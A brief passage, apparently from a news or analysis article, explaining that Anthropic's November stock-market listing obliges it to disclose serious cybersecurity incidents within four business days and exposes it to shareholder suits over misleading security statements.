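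Anthropic's stock-market listing in November also legally obliges it, like other American public companies, to disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements about security, which gives the company a financial reason to describe its weaknesses accurately.
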